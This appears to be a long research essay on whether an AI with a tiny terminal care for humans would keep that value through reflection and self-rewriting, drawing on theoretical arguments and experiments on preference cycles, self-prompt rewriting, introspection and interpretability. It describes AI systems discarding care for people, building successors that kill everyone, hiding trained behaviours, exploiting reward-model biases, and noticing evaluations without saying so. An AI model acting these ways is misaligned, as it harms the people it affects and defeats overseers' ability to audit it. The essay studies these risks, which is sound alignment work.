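In one of Soares's examples, an AI is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but indifferent to people it cannot see. Humans have a similar gap, since the urge to save a drowning child also depends on the situation. The AI could close the gap by extending its kindness to everyone, but it might discard the kindness instead. In another example, the AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthlessness when it thinks about game theory. It decides that the game theory is right, removes its kindness, and finds other ways to get the benefits that kindness provided. Soares granted that each story is implausible, but he told them to show how much could depend on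 details nobody can foresee.

The camera example fits two different values, and a small calculation, which is not in Soares's essay, shows how they differ. Suppose first that the AI has a lasting concern, with a weight of 10⁻⁹, for the people who have stood in front of its camera, and none for anyone else. Keeping everyone alive takes 10⁻¹² of its resources. If it extends its concern to everyone, it loses at most 10⁻¹² by its present standards, because it spends those resources on strangers. If it discards the concern, it loses 10⁻⁹, because the people it cares about die. So if it wants to treat everyone alike, it loses at most a thousandth as much by extending its concern as by discarding it.

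But an AI that cares about people only while it is looking at one would, like the AI whose care lapses while it tidies its code, discard its kindness if it edited itself in an empty room, as Soares feared. When someone is watching, it might behave identically to an AI that always cares about people.

### Curiosity replaced by calculation

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that starts with an impulse to explore whatever is new to it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard curiosity as a rough substitute for calculating the value of information, which is how much a discovery would improve later decisions. A curious AI might be equally drawn to an unusual beetle and an unexplored hillside. An AI that calculated the value of information would survey the hillside if the survey took one unit of resources and had a 10 per cent chance of finding ore worth 50 units. It would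 ignore the beetle unless studying it could improve some decision.

Once an AI can do this calculation well, the impulse is mostly a distraction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to remove it unless the AI has come to value curiosity for its own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a mind without any delight in discovery would still investigate things, because the calculation gives it enough reason to.

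This is a good argument about curiosity as a means. Even an ideal agent would replace a crude means with a better one, and Bostrom's goal-content integrity applies to final goals, not means. Kindness could be a means too. Soares pointed out that our ancestors' kindness helped them form alliances, and that an AI could get allies through a reputation for honesty or by making its thinking easy for others to read. But these can replace kindness only for an AI that values kindness as a way to get allies. If the AI wants people to live well, a reputation for honesty is no substitute, especially once people have nothing left to offer it.

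In a trained system, there may be no clear answer to whether a motivation is a means or an end. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people blur the two. Someone who has driven the same route to the shops a hundred times may grow fond of it and miss it after moving away. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks the line is blurry for AI systems too. His *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) discusses Scrooge, who comes to value warm company over money. Scrooge may have changed his final goal, or he may always have wanted happiness and found a better way to get it. An AI that examined a faint kindness in itself might similarly conclude that it was a value or a leftover habit, and would have reason to keep it only if it concluded that it was a value.

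### Trade-offs and inconsistencies

If K is a terminal value, the AI needs a further reason to delete it. P, the AI's main goal, conflicts with K whenever people need something that the AI could use. If there is ore under a village, the two goals favour different actions, but the weighted sum U determines which action the AI prefers. A shopper who wants good coffee and low prices has the same kind of conflict and does not stop caring how coffee tastes in order to resolve it.

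An inconsistency is different. Petersen's example is a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres. Another kind is a cycle of preferences. For example, a newly trained AI might consider three plans for Earth: cover the planet with factories and kill everyone, build factories everywhere except in a reserve for people, or leave Earth alone. It prefers full coverage to the reserve, and the reserve to leaving Earth alone, because each gives it more paperclips. But when it compares full coverage directly with leaving Earth alone, the deaths are so conspicuous that it prefers to leave Earth alone. Someone could keep it switching between the plans forever and charge it a small fee for each switch.

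To break the cycle, the AI has to reverse at least one of the three preferences.

| Preference it reverses | New ranking, best first | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage over the reserve | Reserve, Earth left alone, full coverage | They live in the reserve |
| The reserve over leaving Earth alone | Earth left alone, full coverage, reserve | They keep the whole Earth |
| Leaving Earth alone over full coverage | Full coverage, reserve, Earth left alone | They die |

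Soares's argument is much stronger for an AI whose preferences form a cycle. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues is about preserving the utility function an agent already has, but no utility function can represent cyclic preferences. One commenter on *niceness is unnatural* asked what criterion an agent would use to choose between consistent sets of terminal values. The three preferences alone cannot provide one, so the outcome might depend on which pair of plans the AI happened to compare first.

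### What it would take to delete a consistent value

An AI that already weighs P and K consistently might still delete K if it also valued having simple goals. Suppose it gives simplicity a weight of 10⁻⁸, ten times that of K. It would delete K if that achieved all the simplicity it wanted, but would keep K if the deletion achieved less than a tenth of it. K might not be the main source of complexity in the AI's goals. Petersen points out that even a paperclip maximizer has to decide whether staples, clips too flimsy to hold paper, and simulated clips count as paperclips. Valuing simplicity also adds a goal, so the AI could simplify its goals by removing that one instead of K.

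Conflict might also waste resources. Petersen discusses Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street developed from an example by Derek Parfit. Hortense does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will care about the pain when Tuesday comes and will cancel the operation, so she has to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. An AI might have separate parts pursuing P and K that obstruct each other in the same way. If this wasted 10⁻⁸ of its resources, deleting K would be better than letting the conflict continue. But Hortense could pay for the anaesthetic, and the AI could set aside the trillionth of its resources that people need. That would end the conflict, and the AI would lose only a thousandth of what it would lose by deleting K.

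The AI might instead settle conflicts by giving everything to the strongest drive. K would then fail to keep people alive, because it has only a billionth of the weight and P would override it in every conflict, including any over whether to keep K. If the AI divided its resources among its drives in proportion to their weights, people would get a billionth of the resources, a thousand times what they need to survive. If it maximized the weighted sum, they would get exactly the trillionth they need.

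Petersen compares an AI that has to balance many reward signals to someone solving a problem with weighted constraints, who sometimes neglects one constraint to satisfy more of the others. That could be bad for K if the AI had to accept or reject each drive as a whole, because K would be a light constraint in conflict with a heavy one, and the AI could not compromise by giving people a trillionth.

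An AI that maximizes a weighted sum would not choose to switch to a rule that ignores K, because it would lose ε by its present standards. But an AI might make the switch by mistake, or might never have used a weighted sum. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a system which revises its own method of improvement may adopt different preferences or accept changes it used to reject. Developers who have shown that the old method is safe therefore also have to check the new one.

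### When the fainter motive wins

A weak value can also win when an agent reflects. Soares's example is a person who greatly enjoys being snide about a rival group but has a slight doubt about it, and who stops after thinking it over. The pleasure was much stronger than the doubt, but Soares thinks we can't infer much from their relative strength about which will win as someone gets better at reflecting.

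A plausible explanation is that the person's other values supported the doubt but not the pleasure. A value's weight in everyday choices may therefore differ from its weight in self-modification. This could help K if the AI's other values support caring about people. It could also hurt K, because a slight dislike of special exceptions might prevail despite being weak.

One commenter on *niceness is unnatural* thought that an agent that already valued altruism for its own sake, and endorsed doing so, would avoid resolving its internal conflicts in any way it could foresee would remove its altruism. The danger would then be greatest earlier, when the AI had partly acquired the value but did not yet endorse it. The commenter agreed with Soares that it is probably hard to connect a value to an AI's reflection well enough for that reflection to make the value permanent.

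In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to people who hope that an AI will improve its own values. They write that an AI that does not care about human welfare probably does not care about caring about it either. That seems right for an AI that gives human welfare no weight. But an AI that gives it any weight, however small, has the usual reason to preserve a goal, even if it does not care about caring.

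Another open question is how often small differences in reflection lead to large differences in values. A commenter on Soares's essay asked for arguments that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people they know who trace their personal philosophies to a single thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt they would have had it later. This suggests that chance affects which values a child acquires, but it is weak evidence that a mind with a settled concern for others would remove that concern.

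Petersen is more optimistic about reflection. He argues that an AI cannot start with a complete specification of any complex goal, so it has to work out its final goals by making its beliefs and desires cohere, and that this makes an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. But he admits that coherence alone may not be enough, granting, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard does, that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximize suffering.

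### Byrnes on internal competition

Byrnes expects a ruthless superintelligence by default, but he doubts that reflection by itself makes a mind ruthless. In a 2025 essay, he discussed what he called the internal competition argument. It concerns an AI that has some consequentialist preferences, which are about how the world turns out after it acts, and some other preferences, such as not wanting to lie. According to the argument, when the AI reflects, the consequentialist preferences suppress the others. Byrnes thought this was probably wrong or at least overstated.

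Byrnes thinks optimization pressure comes from the AI, which optimizes only what it wants to optimize, though people sometimes describe the pressure as an outside force. He compared an AI's non-consequentialist preferences to a sincere wish to be a good friend, which a person may pursue with all their intelligence. He objected to the common picture of an AI that follows such preferences grudgingly and looks for loopholes.

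A commenter offered a narrower version of the argument. An AI that wants more human lives will build a successor that wants the same. But an AI that only wants to avoid committing murder itself may build a successor without that preference, because the successor's murders would not be its own. The commenter compared this to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels that disgust may be happy to hire a person who doesn't mind insects, and might agree to lose the disgust if it got in the way of something important.

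Byrnes answered that a desire for the world to keep a certain property at all times would carry over to successors, even though it isn't only about the distant future. He thought a sense of responsibility might carry over too, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has still been a bad friend. Greenblatt said he would pass on the moral norms he endorsed. He found it bizarre to endorse a norm for yourself but not for a successor, because your future self is also a successor. The commenter agreed that an AI that valued integrity and had instructions to pass it on would probably try to do so, but doubted anyone knew how to build such preferences so that they would hold up as the AI became more intelligent.

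K is about how well humans fare, so the commenter's argument would not remove it. But training might produce a reluctance to harm people rather than a wish for them to live. An AI with only that reluctance could keep it forever and still build a successor that killed everyone. Giving the reluctance more weight would not help, because the AI would not count the successor's killings as harm it had done itself.

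### Experiments with models that revise their preferences

An AI's alignment is reflectively stable if the AI would keep the same goals when given the choice to modify itself. An early experimental study, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), suggested that models might lose this stability as they got better at long tasks. These tasks require a model to step back from a failing plan and reconsider it. A model that did this thoroughly might also reconsider its highest goals and decide to change them.

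Lucassen and colleagues ran three experiments on OpenAI models. In the first, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that were hard to factor and told them to try factoring first. They interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether they should change method. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, which suggests its judgement of the plan was connected to its actions. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

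The second experiment used a gambling game with three levers whose average payouts were 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst. GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did not rank in a consistent order, and no model reliably settled on the best lever.

The third experiment is closest to Soares's argument. The researchers repeatedly drew six random cards from the card game Dominion, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card in each pair they would rather have, and looked for cycles in the answers. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked about a remaining cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it in all six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

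These models are several generations old, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The result fits the claim that more capable systems want to remove their inconsistencies. But Dominion cards are only a means of winning the game, and a player can break a cycle without ceasing to value any of them. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model would give up something it valued for its own sake.

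Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave newer models more freedom. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro, repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each began with an empty prompt, tested new versions in conversations, and either adopted a version or declared that it had finished. In some of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned goal, while in others its task was to become better or happier.

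Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of every model's runs, usually from the first version. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty. GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro kept adding and removing values, while the Claude models tended to lose them by shortening their prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the clearest example of simplification. While trying to make itself happier, it expanded its prompt from 269 words to 371, then cut it over four more versions to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It had concluded that it didn't need instructions for carrying out its values. The final prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty, but it kept the pleasure of curiosity, which Yudkowsky and Soares expected a reflecting AI to replace with a calculation.

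When the models were trying to improve themselves, 99 per cent of their prompts mentioned the user, on average across models. Only 31 per cent did when the models were trying to become happier, although mentions of humans in general stayed at a similar level.

All this evidence comes from the text of the prompts. Removing a word from a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably still helpful with its eight-word prompt. Stroganov also found that a model could rewrite its prompt many times without noticeably changing its answers. When GPT-4o blindly judged 20 sampled changes from its own attempts to improve itself, it could not reliably tell which version gave the better answer. The exact rates are uncertain because each combination of model and task had only three runs.

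A model's self-concept may also affect which changes it would accept. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that training models on descriptions of themselves altered their stated preferences about being modified and about how to set up their successors. Some of the trained models rejected changes more often than the originals did, sometimes even when the description contained no goals or preferences. The models chose between hypothetical options and had no access to their own parameters. Still, the finding suggests that a model that thinks of itself as caring about people might be more reluctant to delete that care than one that regards it as a habit left over from training.

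## Whether an AI knows its own weak values

An AI can decide whether to keep K, its slight care for humans, only if it knows it has K. Training shapes how a system behaves without giving it a list of what it values. A network might always choose the cleaner of two factory sites that are equally good for paperclips, yet contain nothing labelled as care for people. If it studied its past decisions to write down its goals, it might find that paperclips explained nearly all of them and write "maximize paperclips". A successor built from that description would choose between such sites at random.

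The AI would then have lost K without considering whether to delete it. Everitt and colleagues' proof that a realistic agent keeps its goals assumes that the agent scores its successors with its actual utility function. An agent that scores them with a written description of that function protects the description instead. If the description omits K, the agent scores a successor that cares only about paperclips slightly above one that spends a trillionth of its resources on humans.

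Omohundro expected self-improving systems to write descriptions of their own goals. In his 2008 talk, he said that developers may at first bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm. The system would foresee that its later versions will also modify themselves, so it would state its present goals clearly for them to follow. Omohundro later added that a complete redesign requires a precise model of the present system, especially its utility function. He saw this step as a way for a system to protect its goals. It would probably protect the main goal, which the system could hardly overlook, but the description might omit a weak value.

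*AI prediction case study 5* questions whether an AI would restate its goals as a utility function. Omohundro relied on a theorem that any agent whose choices do not fit a utility function can be exploited, like the AI with cyclic preferences that spends resources to keep switching plans. The case study objects that the theorem does not directly imply that the AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. An AI that copied itself whole could also keep K without any self-knowledge.

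### How many choices reveal a small weight

An AI could look for K in its own decisions, much as economists infer what shoppers value from what they buy. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in concrete cases.

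A standard result about averages gives a rough idea of how many decisions the AI would need. Its application to K is an illustration and comes from no published work. Suppose that each choice gives the AI one reading of K's weight, equal to the true weight ε plus random noise with a standard deviation (its typical size) of σ. Averaging n readings shrinks the typical error to σ/√n. The weight begins to stand out from zero when this error is no larger than ε, which requires about

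n = (σ/ε)².

| Weight of K | Choices needed if σ = 1 | Choices needed if σ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁶ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹² |

If σ is 1, an AI examining a million choices a second would find a weight of one thousandth in one second and a weight of one millionth in about twelve days. A weight of one billionth would take more than 30,000 years. The AI would need four times as long to be reasonably confident, with an average two standard errors above zero.

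The noise is so large because ordinary options differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes this problem in data on human choices, where it is generally unclear which of several differences led to a person's choice. Two factory sites might differ in ore, power supply and distance from a port, all of which matter far more to the AI than a slightly cleaner river.

More data helps only if the errors are random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models often gave different weights to identical investment portfolios when the labels or positions changed. Suppose such a bias adds 0.01 to every reading of a weight that is really one millionth. A trillion readings would average about 0.010001, and an AI that did not know about the bias would think it cared ten thousand times more about people than it does. The AI could cancel a position bias by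 swapping the positions in half the tests, but only if it suspected the bias.

Some models may have no single weight to find. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports tests in which seven open-weight models repeatedly compared pairs of city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes, and outcomes of a runaway-car dilemma. Their preferences were inconsistent in ways that no single utility function could explain, even with any amount of noise added. This held after the researchers controlled for wording, order and labels. A mixture of several rankings predicted new choices better than one ranking did. An AI like this might care about people under one ranking but not under another, so its average weight on K would not accurately describe either ranking.

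### Tests that isolate K

An AI can ask itself what it would do if two options were equally good for paperclips and differed only in what happened to people, instead of waiting for such a choice to arise. This removes most of the noise. Because the formula squares σ, reducing σ by a factor of a thousand reduces the number of choices needed by a factor of a million. If only K could influence the decision, a single test would show that K existed.

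Other tests could measure ε. The AI could ask itself whether it would give up a millionth of its resources to save humanity, then try a larger or smaller share depending on the answer. If its answers contained no noise, four questions would determine ε to within a factor of ten, for any value between 1 and 10⁻¹².

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 language models on selected cases in which they had to pick between tasks and then perform the one they picked. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help. A model might easily omit that habit when describing itself. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which suggests that noise may become less of a problem as systems improve.

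Some noise would remain in an isolated test if the AI could do only limited processing. In the earlier example based on Ortega and Braun's theory, such an agent picked the clean factory site only 50.025 per cent of the time. Telling this apart from a coin toss would take about four million tests, which is far fewer than 10¹⁸, and a computer could run them quickly.

The AI also has to think of testing for K. If it had no idea what it might care about, it would have to test many possible values, and some would appear to matter by chance. If it tested a million values it did not have and accepted any whose average was at least two standard errors above zero, it would wrongly accept about 23,000. Requiring five standard errors would probably eliminate these false positives, but each test would need 25 times as many choices as the formula gives. Care for humans is an obvious candidate for an AI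 that people built and trained on human writing. A narrower value, such as concern for people who have stood in front of its camera, would be easier to miss.

### What language models can report about their preferences

An AI that could report its values directly might not need to infer them from its choices. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data predicted it, which suggests that it had some access to information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal.

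*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) noted that a model could make such predictions by working out its answer in advance, without knowing the reasons for it. The paper built on *Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on examples of cautious or risky choices. The models could then report that they were risk-averse or risk-seeking, even though the examples never described the tendency. Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could report exact weights as well as these broad tendencies.

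Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Random weights between −100 and +100 determined how much each character liked or disliked each attribute. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

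The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the learned ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match. The same models without the preference training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not given them. The best correlation Plunkett and colleagues knew of for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80.

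Plunkett and colleagues did not establish whether the models were introspecting or had learned to describe themselves correctly as a side effect of training. An AI about to rebuild itself could use a correct description from either source. The bigger problem is that the experiment hardly tests small weights. Of the 500 random weights, only about five would fall between −1 and 1. Even a weight of 1 is a hundredth of the largest possible weight, which is ten million times the relative weight of a K weighted at one billionth.

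The correlation can also be high even when every small weight is lost. If a model reported all the weights between −10 and 10 as zero and got the others exactly right, its correlation would still be about 0.9995. A successor built from that report would make nearly all the same choices about condos but would lack a tenth of the original preferences.

A preference can also guide a model's choices long before the model can report it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and compared two copies of the largest model, saved at different points in its training.

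| Copy of the 32-billion-parameter model | Correlation of its choices with the intended weights | Correlation of its reports with its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained the model to report its weights. If the earlier copy had written down its preferences for a successor, it would have described them poorly, although it acted on them quite well. The smaller models learned to choose about as well as the largest but did not learn to report the new preferences accurately. Two of them tended to report the opposite of how they chose.

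Atkinson and colleagues found a likely reason by removing the effects of training from one group of layers after another. In the later copy, the information about preferences was five or six layers earlier. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if the information is in place before the layers that handle verbal reports. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, it reported its preferences much better than when they trained all 40. Whether an AI can report K may therefore depend on where training stored it as well as on its weight.

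This experiment did not test tiny preferences either. Atkinson and colleagues scaled each character's weights to make the largest 100 and rounded the rest to whole numbers, so a preference with a thousandth of the largest weight would have become zero.

### Hidden habits and injected thoughts

With suitable training, models can report habits they would not otherwise mention. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small add-on that made each version describe its own behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to confess. An AI investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool.

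The add-on worked less well on a model with many habits that served a single purpose. That model had learned 52 ways to exploit biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. The model reported 16 of them with the add-on and only two without. It never reported that it was trying to get high scores. A successor built from its answers would therefore lack most of the habits, as well as the goal behind them.

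The closest thing to a weak value in this study is a group of "rare quirks", behaviours that each appeared in only 6 to 15 per cent of a model's training examples. But these behaviours were rare rather than low in weight, and even 6 per cent is far more than a billionth.

Shenoy and colleagues also found that the add-on detected a behaviour less often if the original model already had that behaviour when the add-on was trained. The detection rate fell from 22 to 8 per cent for one behaviour and from 26 to 10 per cent for another. An AI that had always cared slightly about people might have similar trouble noticing that it did, because it would have no earlier version without that care to compare itself with.

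The add-on also often reported behaviours that a model did not have. Such an error could do more harm than an omission. If an AI gave a value it did not hold a weight of one thousandth in its successor's goals, that value would easily override K.

Models are also unreliable at noticing their passing internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in a Claude model, then added that pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when it was injected at a suitable layer and strength. This figure cannot be converted into a value of ε, because a passing thought about capital letters has no weight in a utility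 function.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model can be wrong about what it intended. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. Someone who could tamper with an AI's internal states might similarly change what it believed about its own values just before it wrote them down.

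*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence that models have special access to their own states as mixed. In one study it covers, models' opinions about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research that found substantial differences between models' stated and revealed preferences. An AI would therefore benefit from checking its description of itself against isolated tests of its choices. No experiment described here tested a weight anywhere near as small as a millionth.

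### Reading values from internal activity

An AI could instead examine its internal activity with the methods researchers use to study neural networks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to turn another model's internal activity into text, and a second to reconstruct the activity from that text. Both are rewarded when the reconstruction is accurate. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

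The translating model gains little accuracy by mentioning a faint value. If K's contribution to the internal activity were a billionth the size of P's, leaving out K would add only about 10⁻¹⁸ as much squared error as leaving out P. However, a value's weight in decisions may differ from its size in the network's activity. The text might also mention people often only because the AI has to predict them, which would not show how much the AI cared about them.

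In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team had found this difficult, but was having more success translating internal activity into text. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translation tools, though its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors look for things like misaligned behaviour, which should be much easier to detect than a value that almost never changes a decision.

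An AI that searched its own written reasoning for signs of K might find fewer of them as it became more capable. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. K could influence a decision through unwritten reasoning without appearing in the text.

A more direct method is to remove part of the network and see what changes, as Atkinson and colleagues did. The AI could switch off the part it suspects of containing K in one copy of itself, then run that copy and an intact one on the same decisions with the same random numbers. Any difference between their choices would then come from the missing part, not from noise. The AI would still have to find the right part and choose decisions that K could affect.

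Rounding also limits how a network can hold a very weak value. Atkinson and colleagues trained their models in a number format called bfloat16, in which 1.001 rounds to 1. If a network using this format added 0.001 for K to a score of 1 for P, the result would still be 1, so the addition could not affect the choice. Even a weaker K could influence decisions if the network handled it separately, for example with a rule that applied only when two options were equally good for P. An AI could easily find such a rule by testing itself on tied options, but might never notice it in ordinary decisions, where ties are rare.

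## Losing a value by accident when checking effort follows weight

An AI can lose K, its slight care for humans, by mistake even if it knows about K and wants to keep it. When the AI rewrites itself, it might drop a line of code or overwrite part of a memory, so it has to decide how hard to look for such errors. If it puts effort where it gains the most, it will check P, its main goal, far more thoroughly than K.

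In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) derived the general rule, which he called the resource balance principle. Suppose two programs share a fixed amount of memory. Each runs faster with more memory, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The system should move memory to whichever program would gain more from it than the other would lose, until the next unit would help both equally. Omohundro applied the same argument to processing time, the accuracy of each computation, and the relative sizes of an animal's heart and lungs. He also noted that words for less common concepts tend to drop out of a language. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement would lead systems to allocate all their physical and computational resources this way.

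### How much checking a small value gets

The following model applies the principle to checking a rewrite. It is an illustration and comes from no published work. Let w be the weight of a value and v the effort that the AI puts into making sure a rewrite has preserved it. Each unit of effort lowers the AI's utility by c, because the AI could have used those resources elsewhere. Effort v cuts the chance of losing the value to e^(−kv), where k measures how well the checks work. The AI chooses v to minimize

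w·e^(−kv) + cv.

One more unit of effort saves about kw·e^(−kv) and costs c. The AI stops when these are equal, which leaves a chance of loss of

e^(−kv) = c/(kw).

If w is below c/k, even the first unit of effort costs more than it saves, so the AI does no checking at all.

The AI gives up c/k in utility each time it divides the chance of loss by e (about 2.7). The table uses c/k = 10⁻¹².

| Weight of the value (w) | Utility spent on checking (cv) | Chance of loss per rewrite | Chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites |
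|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the main goal) | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹² | 0.999999999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.999 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 0.37 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0 | 1 | 0 |

P gets only four times as much effort as a K with a weight of one billionth, but is a billion times less likely to disappear. The AI could protect K as well as P with another 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ of effort, about 2 per cent of what K is worth. It doesn't, because the extra effort would reduce the AI's expected loss by only 10⁻¹². In every row, the weight multiplied by the chance of loss is 10⁻¹², so by the AI's standards all its values are equally well protected.

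Over a thousand rewrites, the AI would spend 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ on checking K, nearly seven times what K is worth. Each check looks worthwhile on its own, as each payment to a blackmailer did in the earlier example. Suppose that K matters only once, after the last rewrite. For each rewrite, the AI spends 6.9 × 10⁻¹² on checking and still has an expected loss of 10⁻¹². An AI that planned ahead and couldn't check with less effort would then protect K only if it expected to make at most about 127 rewrites first.

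The model's assumption that a rewrite always destroys an unchecked value is too pessimistic. If an unchecked rewrite deletes K only one time in a million, K has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a thousand of them. The formula c/(kw) therefore gives the largest chance of loss that the AI will tolerate. The actual chance may be much smaller, depending on how often rewrites damage values by accident.

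### One check for every value

An AI that stores its values together doesn't need to check them one at a time. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to keep redundant copies of their data in different places and use error detection. He called the utility function the most precious part of a system, and in his talk he said that keeping it from being "accidentally mutated" would be a very high preference.

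A common form of error detection is a checksum, a short number calculated from a whole file. Changing any part of the file will almost certainly change the number. If P and K are in the same file, the AI checks the file to protect P, and K has the same one-in-a-trillion chance of loss as P, whatever K's weight. Even a value with a weight of 10⁻¹⁵, which the AI would never check separately, would almost certainly survive a thousand rewrites.

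This works only if K is in the file to begin with. If the AI overlooked K when describing its goals, the checksum would protect a file that leaves K out.

A trained network may have no such file. Its values are spread through the same parameters as its skills, and training changes those parameters to improve the skills. A comparison with the old copy would always find differences, so the AI would have to work out which of them affected K. Copying the whole network exactly would preserve K but leave the AI no better at anything.

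A checksum also misses changes in the code that uses the file. Suppose K measures how well people are doing and relies on a separate program to recognize people. If a rewrite replaces that program with one that fails to recognize people underground, the AI may flood an occupied mine even though K's file is intact. A checksum can also raise a false alarm, because translating the file into a new format changes the checksum even if the meaning stays the same.

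In these cases the AI has to test what the new version does, and random tests will mostly miss K. If K affects one decision in a million, and the AI replays 10,000 randomly chosen past decisions, the chance that K affects any of them is only 1 per cent. A single test that isolates K, like those described earlier, would do better. If an unchecked rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting K, a test that always catches the error is worth up to 10⁻¹² to the AI each time. That is very little, but the AI might lose even less by spending a fraction of a second on the test.

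### Small planning errors that grow

An AI can also lose a value by choosing a slightly bad rewrite of itself, even if it carries out that rewrite perfectly. Tětek and colleagues studied this with the model that Everitt and colleagues had used for perfect planners. As before, each step yields a utility of at most 1, discounted by a factor γ per step, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ).

Tětek and colleagues gave the agent four kinds of fault and calculated how much future value it might have lost by step t. They write the size of the error as ε, but the table uses δ to avoid confusion with K's weight. The illustrative examples use δ = 10⁻⁹ and γ = 0.99, which limits the agent's possible loss to 100.

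| Fault | Largest possible loss of future value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may choose an option up to δ worse than the best | min(δ/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 10⁻⁹ at step 1, 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ at step 1,001, and everything by about step 2,520 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to δ per step | 2δ/(1−γ) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ at any step |
| Its predictions are wrong by up to δ per step | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−δ)) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ at any step |
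| It discounts the future too steeply | about (2γ*^h − 1)/(1−γ*) | about 42 at any step, if its factor is 0.98 instead of 0.99 |

In the last row, γ* is the correct discount factor, and h is the number of steps it takes the agent's own discounting to halve a utility.

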